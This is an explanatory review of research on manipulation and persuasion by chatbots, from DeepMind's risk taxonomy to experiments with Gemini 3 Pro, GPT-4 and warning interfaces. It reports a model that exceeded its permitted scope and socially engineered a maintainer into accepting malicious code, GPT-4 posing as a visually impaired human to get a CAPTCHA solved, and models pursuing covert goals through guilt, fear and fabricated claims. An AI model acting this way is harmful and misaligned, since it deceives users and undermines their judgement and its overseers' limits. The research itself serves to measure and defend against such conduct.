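# Manipulation and nudging by conversational AI, from Weidinger's taxonomy to persuasion experiments

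## What Weidinger and colleagues warned of, and what counts as manipulation

A conversational agent, or chatbot, is a computer system that converses with its user. Most chatbots today run on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text which words are likely to follow others. People ask chatbots what to cook, whether to worry about a symptom or how to invest, and the replies can change what they believe or do, which is usually why they asked. Research on manipulation by chatbots concerns changes brought about in an objectionable way, for example by exploiting a user's weakness or telling a falsehood. Much of this research has gone into defining "objectionable".

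DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published an early warning in December 2021, about a year before the release of ChatGPT. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues sorted 21 risks into six areas. The fifth area covers harms that arise when people trust a chatbot too much or treat it as human, and one of its entries is titled "Creating avenues for exploiting user trust, nudging or manipulation".

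In an invented example of this entry, a user asks a chatbot what to cook for dinner, and it replies that it depends on her mood and asks how she is feeling. A friend might reply the same way. But the user wanted a recipe, and if she answers, the chatbot's operator learns something about her emotional state that a recipe search would not have shown.

Weidinger and colleagues warn that people may trust a chatbot that talks like a person in the way they trust one another. They may then reveal thoughts and moods that would otherwise be hard to learn, and whoever collects this information can use it for surveillance or to build addictive products. People may also confide in a chatbot precisely because they know it is not human and do not fear its judgement. The chatbot may encourage this by using nudging or framing to steer the conversation towards topics on which people reveal more.

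They borrow Thaler and Sunstein's definition of "nudging" as any aspect of how a choice is presented that predictably alters people's behaviour without forbidding an option or significantly changing the economic incentives. The same footnote gives a much more critical definition from Hausman and Welch, who describe nudging as the use of flaws in human judgement to influence behaviour.

The entry ends by comparing chatbots to recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or game on an online platform. If developers optimise chatbots for the same measures as these systems, users may have the same problems, such as excessive use and time they later regret spending. Weidinger and colleagues labelled all of this "anticipated", meaning that researchers still had to establish how likely the harm was and in what circumstances it would matter.

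Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues split the 2021 entry in two when they condensed the work for a conference as *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (2022). One half covers trust and private information. The other covers nudging, deception and manipulation, and begins by observing that people in conversation show well-known cognitive biases, which a chatbot might learn to trigger. Both halves were still classified as "anticipated" risks. The split was an improvement because the 2021 entry had combined two problems that can occur separately. A chatbot may find out too much about someone, and it may change her mind by unfair means.

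The evidence was limited, and little of it came from language models talking to people. One study had found that people told a human-like chatbot more about themselves than they told a machine-like one. Kim and Sundar had shown in 2012 that people respond socially to human-like chatbots even when they know that no human is there. For deception, Weidinger and colleagues relied on a 2017 experiment in which Lewis and colleagues had software agents negotiate with each other in ordinary language. The agents learned to deceive because it served their goals, although nobody had designed them to. It was unknown whether an assistant built for another task, such as cooking, would do the same, and whether people would believe it.

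### Evidence since 2021

Researchers have since tested the privacy half of the warning. King's College London's *AI chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* reports that chatbots maliciously designed to extract data got users to reveal up to 12.5 times more personal information. The researchers used off-the-shelf models and tried three strategies: direct requests, appeals to the user's own benefit, and reciprocity. The result shows what a dishonest operator can get with ordinary tools, which is worse than Weidinger and colleagues could demonstrate in 2021, but it gives no estimate for assistants whose operators aren't trying to extract personal data.

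A chatbot can also infer things the user never states. Weidinger and colleagues listed the inference of private traits as a separate anticipated risk, and noted that researchers were already predicting political orientation, age and addiction relapses from people's posts. Language models have made this much easier. A model can pick up small clues in someone's collected online writing and infer facts they never meant to disclose.

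Much of the newer evidence on influence comes from the British government. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) draws on dozens of studies with over 80,000 participants. It also describes an incident from the summer of 2026 in which a model trying to solve a cyber security challenge went beyond its permitted scope. The model used social engineering (tricks aimed at people rather than machines) on the human maintainer of an open-source project to get malicious code accepted. One incident doesn't show how often this happens, but the model used an unsanctioned tactic on a person, so it is hard to keep calling the risk merely anticipated.

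Researchers from Oxford and the Institute also came closest to testing the chain described in the 2021 entry, in which human-likeness leads to trust and trust leads to disclosure. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They used a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity, to control how far the chatbot sought a relationship with the user. Adding the vector produces humour, simulated emotion and signs of interest in the user, while subtracting it produces cold, formal replies. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five settings and to conversations about either personal matters or British policy.

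On scales of 0 to 100, people with the relationship-seeking versions felt about ten points better understood than people with the relationship-avoiding ones, and about six points sadder when conversations ended. They were also more comfortable sharing personal information, but only by 2.5 points. The topic affected comfort more. People assigned to emotional conversations were 6.7 points more comfortable sharing than those who discussed policy, and the gap grew from about four points in the first week to about nine in the fourth. In the dinner example, then, the question about the user's mood may do more to draw her out than the friendly tone. But the study measured comfort, which people can report without revealing anything.

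Kirk and colleagues' results also give some support to the comparison with recommender systems. They report that the relationship-seeking chatbot's lead in how engaging people found it shrank from 11 points at the start to four by the twentieth session. Over the same month, sadness at the end of conversations rose, more steeply for the relationship-seeking versions, and there was no discernible benefit to participants' psychological and social health. The summary of a talk by the Institute's Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, describes such patterns as addiction-like. That is a strong word for differences of a few points, and the rise in sadness came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Still, a developer who chose between models on first impressions would overrate a model whose appeal fades with use.

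It is unclear whether the relationship-seeking chatbot manipulated anyone. It made people attached to it and slightly more willing to confide, but a good nurse does the same. The 2021 entry doesn't settle the question because it defines nudging but not manipulation.

### One supplement, several ways to recommend it

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), also largely from DeepMind, supplied the missing definitions three years later. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she is always tired, and the chatbot recommends iron tablets.

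A chatbot's recommendation is persuasion if it shapes what a user believes or does and she could, at least in theory, resist it. The term covers both good and bad methods, but it excludes coercion, such as threatening to send her medical history to her employer unless she buys what the chatbot recommends. It also excludes exploitation, which means taking unjust advantage of someone's circumstances.

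Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. For example, a chatbot persuading a user to take iron tablets might point to the low iron reading in the blood test she has pasted into the conversation, explain how low iron can cause tiredness, and mention the tablets' side effects. The user has to be able to follow the explanation. If the chatbot overwhelms her with haematology she cannot understand, El-Sayed and colleagues count this as manipulation masked as rational persuasion.

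Their definition of manipulation has three parts. The output must be likely to convince the user to form, strengthen or change a belief, preference or behaviour. It must do so by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics (the shortcuts people use to decide quickly) or by misrepresenting information, and in ways likely to subvert or degrade her decision-making. The chatbot that tells her a mother who cared about her children would not put this off meets all three by exploiting her guilt, even if it has said nothing false.

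Deception is the form of manipulation that instils a false belief, as when the chatbot cites a clinical trial that never took place. A nudge, as Thaler and Sunstein define it, would look milder. If the user asked for help with her weekly shopping list, the chatbot would include the tablets by default. She could delete them with one tap, and the price would be the same either way.

These cases are clear-cut, but El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to draw in practice. They give the example of a fitness coach who, in the same session, cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client about his body. The chatbot can likewise quote the blood test and then bring up the children. If she buys the tablets, the purchase alone doesn't show which of the two led her to do so. Any experiment that measures only whether people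 changed their minds has the same problem.

The definitions support a distinction between outcome harm, which follows from what a person comes to believe or do, and process harm, which lies in how she got there, whatever the result. Suppose the chatbot argues honestly from good evidence, but the tablets injure the woman because she has an undiagnosed condition that makes her body store too much iron. She suffers outcome harm but no process harm. If the chatbot instead persuades her through guilt and the tablets cure her tiredness, the outcome is fine, but on this view the chatbot has still wronged her because it bypassed her judgement. Philosophers call such a wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts against the act but other considerations can outweigh it.

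El-Sayed and colleagues focus on the process of manipulation rather than its outcomes, for five reasons. First, a chatbot can adapt to each reply and work over long conversations, in steps too small to notice. Second, people agree more readily that manipulation is wrong than that a given outcome is bad. For example, advice to count calories can help one user but endanger another who is already underweight. Third, process is easier to address because outcomes have many causes. Fourth, companies had mostly policed outcomes, for instance by barring content that encourages self-harm, and had neglected process. Fifth, manipulation makes bad outcomes more likely by impairing choice, so a remedy aimed at the process would prevent many harms at once.

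That last reason matters most, and it depends on the empirical assumption that manipulative replies change minds more than other replies do. If they don't, removing them would still spare people an indignity, but it would prevent less harm than hoped. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) later tested this assumption on 10,101 people in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*.

### Hidden, deliberate, or merely a nudge?

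Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. Susser and colleagues think it does. Their 2019 definition, which El-Sayed and colleagues quote, says that to manipulate someone is to influence her decisions intentionally and covertly by exploiting her vulnerabilities. Klenk has answered that there are counterexamples. The remark about the children looks like one, because the woman may see exactly what the chatbot is doing, resent it, and buy the tablets anyway. Blumenthal-Barby calls this "reason-countering" influence, which stirs up an emotion the person is aware of, as distinct from "reason-bypassing" influence, which works outside her awareness.

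The 2024 definition doesn't require manipulation to be covert, although a footnote on coercion in the same paper still describes manipulation as relying on covert tactics. Dropping the requirement seems right, because a chatbot can manipulate people by making them feel guilty even if it tells them beforehand that it will.

It is harder to say whether manipulation requires intent. Susser and colleagues say it does. The 2024 definition doesn't require intent and is based on the likely effect of outputs on the person who reads them. But in 2026 Akbulut and colleagues, who say they build on the 2024 framework, describe manipulation as "deliberately circumventing or depreciating" someone's capacity to reason. "Deliberately" is easy to apply to a human salesman, but for a chatbot it could refer to the operator who wrote its instructions or to some goal inside the model, and people disagree about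 whether models have goals in the relevant sense.

Whether manipulation requires intent matters because chatbots may be most likely to become manipulative without anyone intending it. Suppose a company trains its shopping assistant on customer ratings and sales, and the assistant starts using flattery and guilt because these sell tablets. If intent is essential, nobody has manipulated the customers, since nobody chose these tactics. The invented trial raises the same problem, because language models often produce false references with no apparent purpose. Under the 2024 wording, a made-up trial that is likely to convince the woman and spoil her decision is manipulative whatever the reason for it. The 2026 paper requires deception to be deliberate, so under its definition the same sentence may be just an error.

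The 2026 team's own method fits the older, output-based definition better. The team counts manipulative tactics in a model's replies, including when nobody has told it to use them, and this doesn't require establishing intent. The output-based definition is more usable for measuring what chatbots do to people, though intent matters more when someone has to decide whom to blame.

Researchers have classified nudging in different ways. In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues treated it as a psychological technique that becomes a hazard when it is opaque, unintended or harmful, and the 2022 version grouped it with deception and manipulation in one entry. El-Sayed and colleagues list default options and anchoring (the influence of the first figure or option a person encounters) under "alteration of choice environment", one of six groups of mechanisms that contribute to AI persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues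 call nudging related to manipulation but distinct from it.

The 2026 separation is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a canteen that puts the fruit at eye level, because the chatbot presents its options in sentences. If it names the expensive tablets first and the cheap ones fourth, it has rearranged the options and may also have exploited a bias. The three-part definition gives a way to decide. A visible default that the woman would endorse on reflection does not degrade her decision, so it is only a nudge. Slipping tablets into a list of forty items, in the expectation that she will not read to the end, probably does degrade her decision. Some nudges, but not all, are therefore manipulation.

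### The European Union's narrower test

Article 5 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, which began to apply in February 2025, draws the line elsewhere. It bans certain manipulative practices, but as Akbulut and colleagues point out, the ban on subliminal techniques and on exploiting vulnerabilities applies only where the practice causes significant harm or is likely to. The 2023 draft quoted by El-Sayed and colleagues sets several conditions. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim *or the effect* of distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision. The person must then make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and significant harm must follow or be likely to follow.

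A high threshold for harm makes sense for a prohibition, since a ban on every appeal to guilt would cover most advertising. It is much less useful for testing a model before release, when nobody has yet been harmed and the model's behaviour is the main thing a tester can observe. Researchers also cannot ethically cause significant harm to volunteers to find out whether a system is capable of it. Akbulut and colleagues therefore study smaller changes in belief and behaviour. They add that a low level of harm to each person may amount to a large one across a society. Suppose a chatbot shames a million tired people into buying iron tablets that have no effect on them, and each person loses perhaps the price of a lunch. The chatbot has manipulated all of them by the 2024 definition, but a regulator would struggle to show significant harm to any of them.

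## How a chatbot can manipulate, and DeepMind's test on 10,101 people

In 2024, El-Sayed and colleagues used a literature review and workshops with academics to sort the ways a chatbot can influence people into six mechanisms. Their aim was to help developers recognize manipulation in a chatbot's replies before it harms anyone.

They call one of these trust and rapport. People agree more readily to requests from someone they like, and a chatbot can easily win favour by agreeing with its user. Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models did this more, even when the user had got a sum wrong. Anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to something that isn't human, often accompanies this rapport. A chatbot that has a name and writes "I" and "me" implies that it has an inner life, which works particularly well on people looking for company.

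Personalisation means fitting a message to its recipient. A chatbot promoting train travel can stress speed to someone in a hurry and emissions to someone worried about her carbon footprint. In 2023, OpenAI reported a real case of deception and lack of transparency. A language model led a person to believe that it was a human with poor eyesight, so that the person would solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep machines out of websites) for it.

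El-Sayed and colleagues list pressure tactics such as threats, scapegoating and gaslighting (making someone doubt her own sense of reality) as manipulative strategies. A milder example is a chatbot warning a user that her friends will disapprove of her choice. The last mechanism is altering the choice environment. For example, patients may judge an operation differently depending on whether a chatbot gives its survival rate or its death rate, although the data are the same. This mechanism also includes cherry-picking, or leaving out relevant information.

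El-Sayed and colleagues then ranked the mechanisms by their risk of process harm, the wrong done to a person by the way a chatbot influences her. Deception and manipulative strategies rank highest because they bypass a person's reasoning. Anthropomorphism, trust and rapport, and changes to the choice environment are in the middle. For instance, a chatbot has to arrange its information somehow, and only some arrangements hide what matters most.

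Personalisation ranks lowest because it leaves the user's judgement intact if the arguments are good. It can even be a duty. For example, someone with a history of burnout should hear the reasons for a holiday that apply to her. The danger is that it makes other mechanisms more effective, as when a chatbot learns that a user is anxious and then frightens her. El-Sayed and colleagues say that the ranking is "not an exact science" and use it only to decide which mechanisms to tackle first. The ranking also doesn't measure how well each mechanism changes minds, which has to be tested by experiment.

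### The test of Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues published one in March 2026. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro for eight manipulative cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, doubt about the user's perception, doubt about the user's environment (such as the news or the people around them), and "othering and maligning", which sets up an out-group and blames it. Most of these cues come from the map's manipulative strategies. None of the eight covers flattery, defaults or cherry-picking.

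The team ran nine studies, one for each combination of subject (public policy, finance or health) and country (Britain, the United States or India). About a third of the participants talked to a model with a covert goal and instructions to pursue it with manipulative cues. For another third, the researchers gave the model the covert goal without telling it to use manipulative cues, and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. Both groups exchanged at least five messages with the model. The control group read information cards that favoured one side.

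In the policy studies, participants rated their support for a proposal, such as police use of live facial recognition, from 0 to 100 before and after. They could then sign a petition and donate part of a bonus (three dollars in the US) to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary 1,000 dollars, or the local equivalent, between a steady fund and a risky one. Later they could stake a small bonus that appeared real on their final split. In the health studies, they chose between two supplements, one more effective and the other with fewer side effects, and could trade their bonus for a trial. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, which participants learned only at the debriefing.

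This design yields two measures. Propensity, a stand-in for process harm, is how often the model's replies contain manipulative cues. Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or actions change compared with the control group.

Akbulut and colleagues report efficacy as odds ratios. In the finance studies, some people at first preferred the fund that the model or the cards argued against. Of those who then talked to the model when it was instructed to manipulate, 327 changed sides and 175 did not, so the odds of changing were 327 to 175, or 1.87. Of those who read the cards, 153 changed sides and 282 did not, which gives odds of 0.54. The odds ratio is 1.87 divided by 0.54, or about 3.4. A ratio of 1 would mean that talking to the model made no difference compared with reading the cards. The share of people who changed sides was 65% with the model and 35% with the cards, so it was not quite twice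 as large, even though the odds ratio was 3.4.

The table shows the results for beliefs as percentages, calculated from the team's counts, to make the studies easier to compare. "Changed sides" covers people who began on the opposite side from the model or cards. "Strengthened" covers people who began neutral or on the same side and moved at least halfway to the end of the scale.

| Outcome | Covert goal and instructions to manipulate | Covert goal only | One-sided cards |
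|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Finance: changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Health: changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |

Actions changed less than beliefs. About 40% of people who had talked to either version of the model signed the policy petition, compared with 34% of those who had read cards. About 15% donated, compared with 12% of the card group, a difference that could be due to chance. In finance, about 61% staked their bonus after talking to a model and 52% after reading cards. In health, the three groups' actions hardly differed.

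The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, judging by the odds ratios. Part of that difference comes from the cards. When the model was instructed to manipulate, the odds ratio for strengthened belief was 4.76 in finance and 1.04 in health, yet the share of people whose belief grew stronger was higher in health. The finance cards swayed hardly anyone, while the health cards, which the team presented as reviews from a focus group, swayed more than half. The model also seems to have performed worse on health. When given only a covert goal, it scored 2.78 out of 5 for being knowledgeable in health, compared with 4.32 in policy. The team suspects that built-in safeguards on medical topics made it stilted.

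Indian participants were more willing than British and American ones to sign up or pay when the topic was policy or health, although their beliefs strengthened less. But the team pooled the conditions for this comparison, so the difference may reflect how people in India respond to petitions and offers in general rather than how easily a chatbot manipulates them.

### More cues, much the same effect

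A language model acting as judge counted the manipulative cues in the policy conversations. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the chatbot was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only a covert goal and not asked to use these tactics. Fear, othering and guilt were the most common cues. The team also generated conversations with simulated users. In these, cues appeared in 1.9% of replies when the chatbot was told simply to help the user decide, and in 22.3% when it was given a side to argue for.

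Yet in the policy studies, where the cue rate more than tripled, the instructions to manipulate made no significant difference to any of the four outcomes. This counts somewhat against the 2024 argument by El-Sayed and colleagues that removing manipulation would also prevent many bad outcomes. The model with only a covert goal still got 46% of its opponents to change sides, though more than nine in ten of its replies contained none of the eight cues. Most of that influence probably came from ordinary one-sided argument. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it counts honest persuasion too.

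Manipulative tactics may still work. The team compared the two versions of the model on twelve outcomes across the three subjects. Three comparisons showed a significant difference, one in finance and two in health, and each time the version told to manipulate had more effect. Nobody counted cues in those conversations, so the extra effect could come from the cues or from something else in the instructions.

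In the policy domain, the relative difference between the 30.3% and 8.8% rates is also smaller over a whole conversation, which is what people respond to. If cues were spread at random over five replies, about 84% of people talking to the instructed model would see at least one, compared with 37% of people talking to the other model.

The count is rough. The automatic judge agreed with experts about 95% of the time on clear examples, but it matched human labels only 57% of the time on a set of borderline replies. Experts who looked at a few of these borderline replies agreed weakly with the judge and not at all with the lay raters.

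The control group also makes the results harder to interpret. Its members read cards, whereas a model can answer questions, hold attention for longer and explain what a fund is. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that these differences may account for some of the effect in finance. People who understand an investment better may also be more willing to put a dollar on it, which isn't manipulation. A third group that talked to a model with no side to argue for would have helped separate these explanations.

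The team also examined which cues correlated with change. Users tended to move less towards the model's side in conversations containing appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those containing othering or doubt about the user's environment. These correlations don't show which cues work, because the researchers didn't assign cues to conversations. A model may well appeal to guilt when a user is already resisting, so the resistance could explain the correlation. The researchers also didn't correct for the number of tests. Eight cues and four outcomes make up to 32 pairs, and one or two of those would pass the usual significance threshold by chance. They had to revise these results after finding a data-filtering error in the original version. The correlations are worth following up in an experiment that varies one cue at a time.

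### A hidden goal may be enough

A smaller experiment with a better control group had already suggested the same thing. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people consult a chatbot about invented dilemmas, such as which product to buy or how to handle a quarrel with a friend. Each dilemma had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants talked to either a neutral assistant that tried to help them, an agent with a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, or an agent with the same goal and a set of established psychological tactics.

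In the emotional dilemmas, 42.3% of decisions shifted to a harmful option after a talk with the agent that had only a hidden goal, 41.5% with the agent that also had the tactics, and 12.8% with the neutral assistant. In the financial dilemmas, the figures were 61.4% with the hidden goal alone, 59.6% with the tactics added, and 28.3% with the neutral assistant, although the abstract gives 62.3% for the hidden goal alone and 35.8% for the neutral assistant. The tactics did not increase harmful decisions in either case. They may have made the agent's motive easier to notice. In the financial group with tactics, 28.9% of people mentioned signs of an ulterior motive unprompted, compared with 13.2% where the agent had only the goal. Most people in every group still called their chatbot helpful.

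Each group had only about 39 people, so the test could have missed a modest benefit from the tactics. In finance the tactics had a larger effect on how people rated the options, but in the emotional dilemmas the effect was smaller. Even without a list of tactics, an agent can flatter or exaggerate on its own, as Gemini did in the policy studies. Both experiments show that telling a model how to manipulate adds little once it has a goal.

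Sabour and colleagues call both of their agents manipulative because the goal was hidden and harmful. Under the 2024 definition, a hidden and harmful goal isn't enough, because manipulation depends on how the agent got its way. Two studies from 2026 make this disagreement harder to avoid. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then let 2,012 people pick a book to receive. People picked a sponsored book 61.2% of the time when a chatbot promoted these titles, and 22.4% when a conventional search engine placed them more prominently. The vast majority didn't notice any steering.

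*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested whether an AI agent could sway experts' choices. Unlike the book recommendations, the agent's advice had no sponsor. In the trial, which Anthropic published in October 2026, 50 specialists in causal inference analysed data with the company's coding agent and recommended a policy. They had to choose between defensible methods four times, and a coin flip decided which method the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that method. The specialists went along with it 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

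The 17-percentage-point effect on their final recommendation was not statistically significant. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This is a minor flaw and is unlikely to explain a result as lopsided as 86%. A better reason for caution is that some specialists may have followed the agent because either method was acceptable.

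This is hard to call manipulation, because the agent gave relevant reasons and was instructed to switch its preference if the data clearly favored the alternative. But the specialists didn't know that the preference was arbitrary, and the agent could have made only honest statements while leaving out the best argument for the alternative. That would be cherry-picking, which is on the 2024 map but not among the eight cues, so a developer who relied on the cue count would miss it.

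### Warning people during the conversation

El-Sayed and colleagues proposed several ways for developers to address manipulation. They could test models on simulated and real people, and have "red teams" try to provoke particular tactics such as gaslighting. They could instruct a model to avoid manipulation, which is easy but unreliable, or use human feedback to train it to do so. They could also study the model's internal workings, or build classifiers, programs that flag manipulative text.

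Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested warning users about manipulation. They had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money, while the chatbot secretly pursued a harmful aim, such as steering them towards high-risk decisions. About half of the participants used an interface called DISARM, which showed a notice after the chatbot's third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic, and users could click it to see the suspect phrase, the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

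Without DISARM, people moved 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the belief the chatbot was promoting. With it, they moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Their trust in the chatbot's intentions also fell, and their intention to act on its advice fell by a smaller amount. Fewer than 5% of their messages challenged the chatbot's motives, and about 40% showed no resistance.

This is a large effect for a few labels, and it conflicts with more pessimistic findings. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026), an article for scientists, reports research in which warning people about a biased AI did not help them avoid its effects. The results may differ because a general warning leaves people without anything specific to look for, whereas DISARM pointed to a phrase they had just read.

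But DISARM had an advantage that no real product would have: its warnings came from the chatbot's own plan, which recorded the tactic it was about to use. Smith and colleagues first tried a classifier that saw only the text. Its agreement with two human annotators was between 0.01 and 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though the annotators themselves agreed only moderately. Gemini's automatic judge also had trouble with borderline replies. Together, these results suggest that the classifiers proposed in 2024 will catch crude manipulation but miss much of the rest. The test was also easier because the chatbot was instructed to back off when a user resisted, while a commercial one might push harder.

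The researchers did not test the labels on an honest chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether DISARM helps people tell good advice from bad or makes them discount whatever carries a label. General trust in AI assistants fell in both groups by the end, after the researchers had revealed the deception to everyone. The belief that assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell further among people who had seen the labels. If a faulty detector put the same labels on sound medical advice, that distrust could itself cause harm.

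## GPT-4 in debates, and what makes AI persuasive

Akbulut and colleagues compared Gemini with information cards, so their study doesn't show whether a chatbot persuades people better than another person would. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had already tested this, with an older model, in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). Between December 2023 and April 2024, they recruited 900 Americans for ten-minute online debates on political and social questions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each person debated either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4.

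The platform assigned each participant a side at random, regardless of her own view. In half the conditions, her opponent received six facts about her: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these facts "astutely" to make its arguments more convincing. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The researchers then converted the ratings so that a higher number always meant more agreement with the opponent.

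Compared with a debate between two humans without personal data, debating GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of ending up in greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2% (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%). GPT-4 without the data raised the odds by 21.9%, but the interval ran from a 16.2% decrease to a 77.3% increase, so this could be chance. Human opponents who received the data did no better than those who didn't. The preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), gives almost the same figures for GPT-4, 81.7% and 21.3%, from 820 people. When it came out, the researchers were still collecting debates in which a human had the data.

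The effect looks smaller when expressed in numbers of people. Suppose 20 out of 100 people with similar starting opinions would agree with a human opponent after the debate. The odds of agreement are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.812 gives 0.453, which means about 31 of the 100 would agree with GPT-4. If 50 would have agreed with the human, about 64 would agree with GPT-4. Across the confidence interval, the number ranges from 24 to 39 people in the first case and from 56 to 72 in the second.

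In every group except the one facing GPT-4 with access to personal data, people tended to move towards the side they had just defended. Someone who spends ten minutes arguing for school uniforms may become more convinced that they are a good idea. Some of GPT-4's lead may therefore come from preventing this shift rather than from persuading people of its own side.

Little in GPT-4's style suggests manipulation. It used more logical and analytical language than the human debaters, who told more stories and appealed more to similarity and trust. About three in four of its opponents recognised it as an AI. People who thought they were debating an AI moved further towards their opponent's position, but this belief may not have caused the shift, since a well-written argument might itself have made them suspect an AI.

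*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that separate the two explanations. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine. Weidinger and colleagues worried in 2021 that chatbots would gain influence by seeming human. Tomaino's results suggest that a chatbot can also gain influence when people know it is a machine, at least on harmless questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening.

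### How much the personal data helped

The 81% figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to humans without it, so it combines any advantage of the model with any advantage of the data. Measuring the effect of personalisation alone requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the data. The 2025 article reported a significant difference between these two conditions because of a calculation error. In an *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues put the increase in odds at 48.7%, with an interval from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher, which is consistent with either a large benefit from personal data or none.

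*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had a large enough sample to measure the benefit precisely. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

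Some models received the participant's initial rating and the reasons for it in the participant's own words. The researchers trained others on this kind of data, along with nine demographic and political details. Overall, personalisation added 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, and no personalisation method added more than one point in any experiment.

Both findings can be right. Salvi and colleagues gave a 2023 version of GPT-4 six demographic facts, and their main result compares it with human debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues tested mostly newer models with different data, and compared each personalised model with a non-personalised model of the same kind. The corrected interval from the debates also includes a very small benefit.

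The debate format, in which GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences per stage, may also matter. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the personal data changed which issues GPT-4 raised rather than how it wrote about them. Choosing the right point for a listener probably matters more when a model has room for only a few points than when it can make twenty.

The model's age is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, also used GPT-4 and found that its tailored political messages were no more persuasive than its generic ones. The evidence so far suggests that having a few facts about someone makes a model only slightly more persuasive, but this evidence applies less to an assistant that has gathered information about its user for years.

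### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues found larger effects from post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different post-training, differed in persuasive effect by 3.5 points. The researchers also built a "reward model" to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and the chatbot sent that one. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of the open models they tested. With this method, a small model that anyone can download became about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so safeguards at the largest companies won't stop other people from getting persuasive AI.

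The instructions given to a model also affected how persuasive it was. The researchers compared eight strategies, including storytelling and moral reframing, which means presenting a position in terms of the listener's own values. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Moral reframing did worse than that basic instruction.

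The likely reason is information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions. This may also explain why instructions to manipulate added so little in the Gemini policy studies. If people respond mainly to the amount of apparent evidence, appeals to guilt and false urgency would have less effect.

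But accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. Across all the models, 81% of claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. The share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. That is about nine or ten inaccurate claims in a short conversation, compared with about two under other instructions.

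The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, and it became less accurate without becoming more persuasive. Training a model on successful conversations raised its accuracy by 4.9 points, with no significant change in persuasiveness. Developers may therefore be able to make these models more truthful without making them less convincing, although this would solve only part of the problem.

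If a chatbot makes 25 claims in nine minutes and over a third are wrong, it isn't using rational persuasion under the 2024 definition, however factual it sounds. DeepMind's eight manipulative cues also don't cover invented statistics.

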